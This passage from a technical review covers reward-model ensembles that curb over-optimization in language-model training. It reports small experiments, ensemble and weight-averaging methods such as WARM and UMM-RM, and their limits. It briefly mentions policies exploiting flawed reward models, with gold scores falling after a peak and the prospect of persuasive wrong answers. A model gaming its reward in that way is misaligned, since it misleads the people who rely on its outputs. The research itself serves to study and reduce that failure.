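The independence assumption is strong because it means a comparison gives no information about other answers of the same kind. Aouad and colleagues still found that the predicted relationship fitted experiments in which a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the data for single reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

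### A small test of the theory

Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote up to 32 answers to each problem. The five reward models together selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single reward model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The five together also overstated the quality of the selected answer by 0.107 less than the average single model, on a scale that leaves out constant offsets.

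At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. The table shows how many correct answers each rule selected, calculated from the published rates.

| Rule | Correct answers selected, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| CARE-SVD | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with uncertainty penalty | 13 |
| Weights based on error covariances | 13 |

No rule was significantly better or worse than the mean, and the three that did better each selected only one more correct answer. The language model was right on 3% of its attempts, so the test gives little evidence about generators that often write good answers. The best single reward model did overrate the answers it selected significantly more than the mean did.

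Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn the bound into a certificate, which is a guarantee for a particular ensemble based on measured errors. This requires an upper limit on v that allows for measurement uncertainty. With 80 problems, the typical estimate of v was 0.017, but the allowance for uncertainty was about 0.61, so the resulting guarantee was no better than the one already provided by the limits of the scoring scale. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

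### Cheaper ensembles

Running five full reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one, and pretraining each separately takes far more. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, describes several ways to share most of the network. Members can have separate final layers on top of one pretrained model, or separate low-rank adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen network. Another option is to run one model several times with dropout.

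Ensemble members that share a network use less memory, but Eisenstein's results suggest that they will often agree on the same bad answers, as Gleave and Irving suspected theirs did. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, model size and the starting model mattered most. Most earlier work had started from general-purpose language models, and the comparison suggests that models already tuned to predict preferences would have been better.

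Weight averaging further reduces the compute needed to run an ensemble. Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced it for reward models in 2024 in a method called WARM, which trains several reward models from the same pretrained model and averages their weights into a single network. This network takes no more compute to run than one member of the ensemble, but it gives only one score, so there is no disagreement between members to penalise.

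Fu and Xue (2026) combine the two ideas in *UMM-RM*. They copy some layers of a language model into eight "experts", train these on preferences, and use learned weights to merge them into one reward model. In reinforcement learning with reward models of 1.1 billion parameters, versions that used one always-active expert plus four or six others at a time generally reached higher gold scores than WARM or ensembles of four separate models. The gold score still fell after its peak.

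The baseline was weak, however. On one set of human preferences, an ordinary reward model chose the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The mean of four models scored 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. Methods that improve on such a poor reward model may not improve on a good one.

Other recent methods apply pessimism at different stages. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each score in best-of-n selection. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) estimates how reliable each reward is and reduces the influence of unreliable ones during reinforcement learning. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains the language model directly on preferences and applies the minimum rule to rewards inferred from an ensemble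 of language models.

Afrin and Shihab also tested larger reward models from different families by combining two DeBERTa models with Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B in a panel. The four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 uncorrelated ones. In best-of-32 selection, moving from one DeBERTa model to the full panel reduced overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, respectively.

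This test used a separate reward model to measure quality, and that model's own errors could make the panel's errors look more correlated than they were. The language models that wrote the answers were also very small. Afrin and Shihab say their results do not establish what would happen with frontier models, which could write persuasive wrong answers that a small model would never produce.
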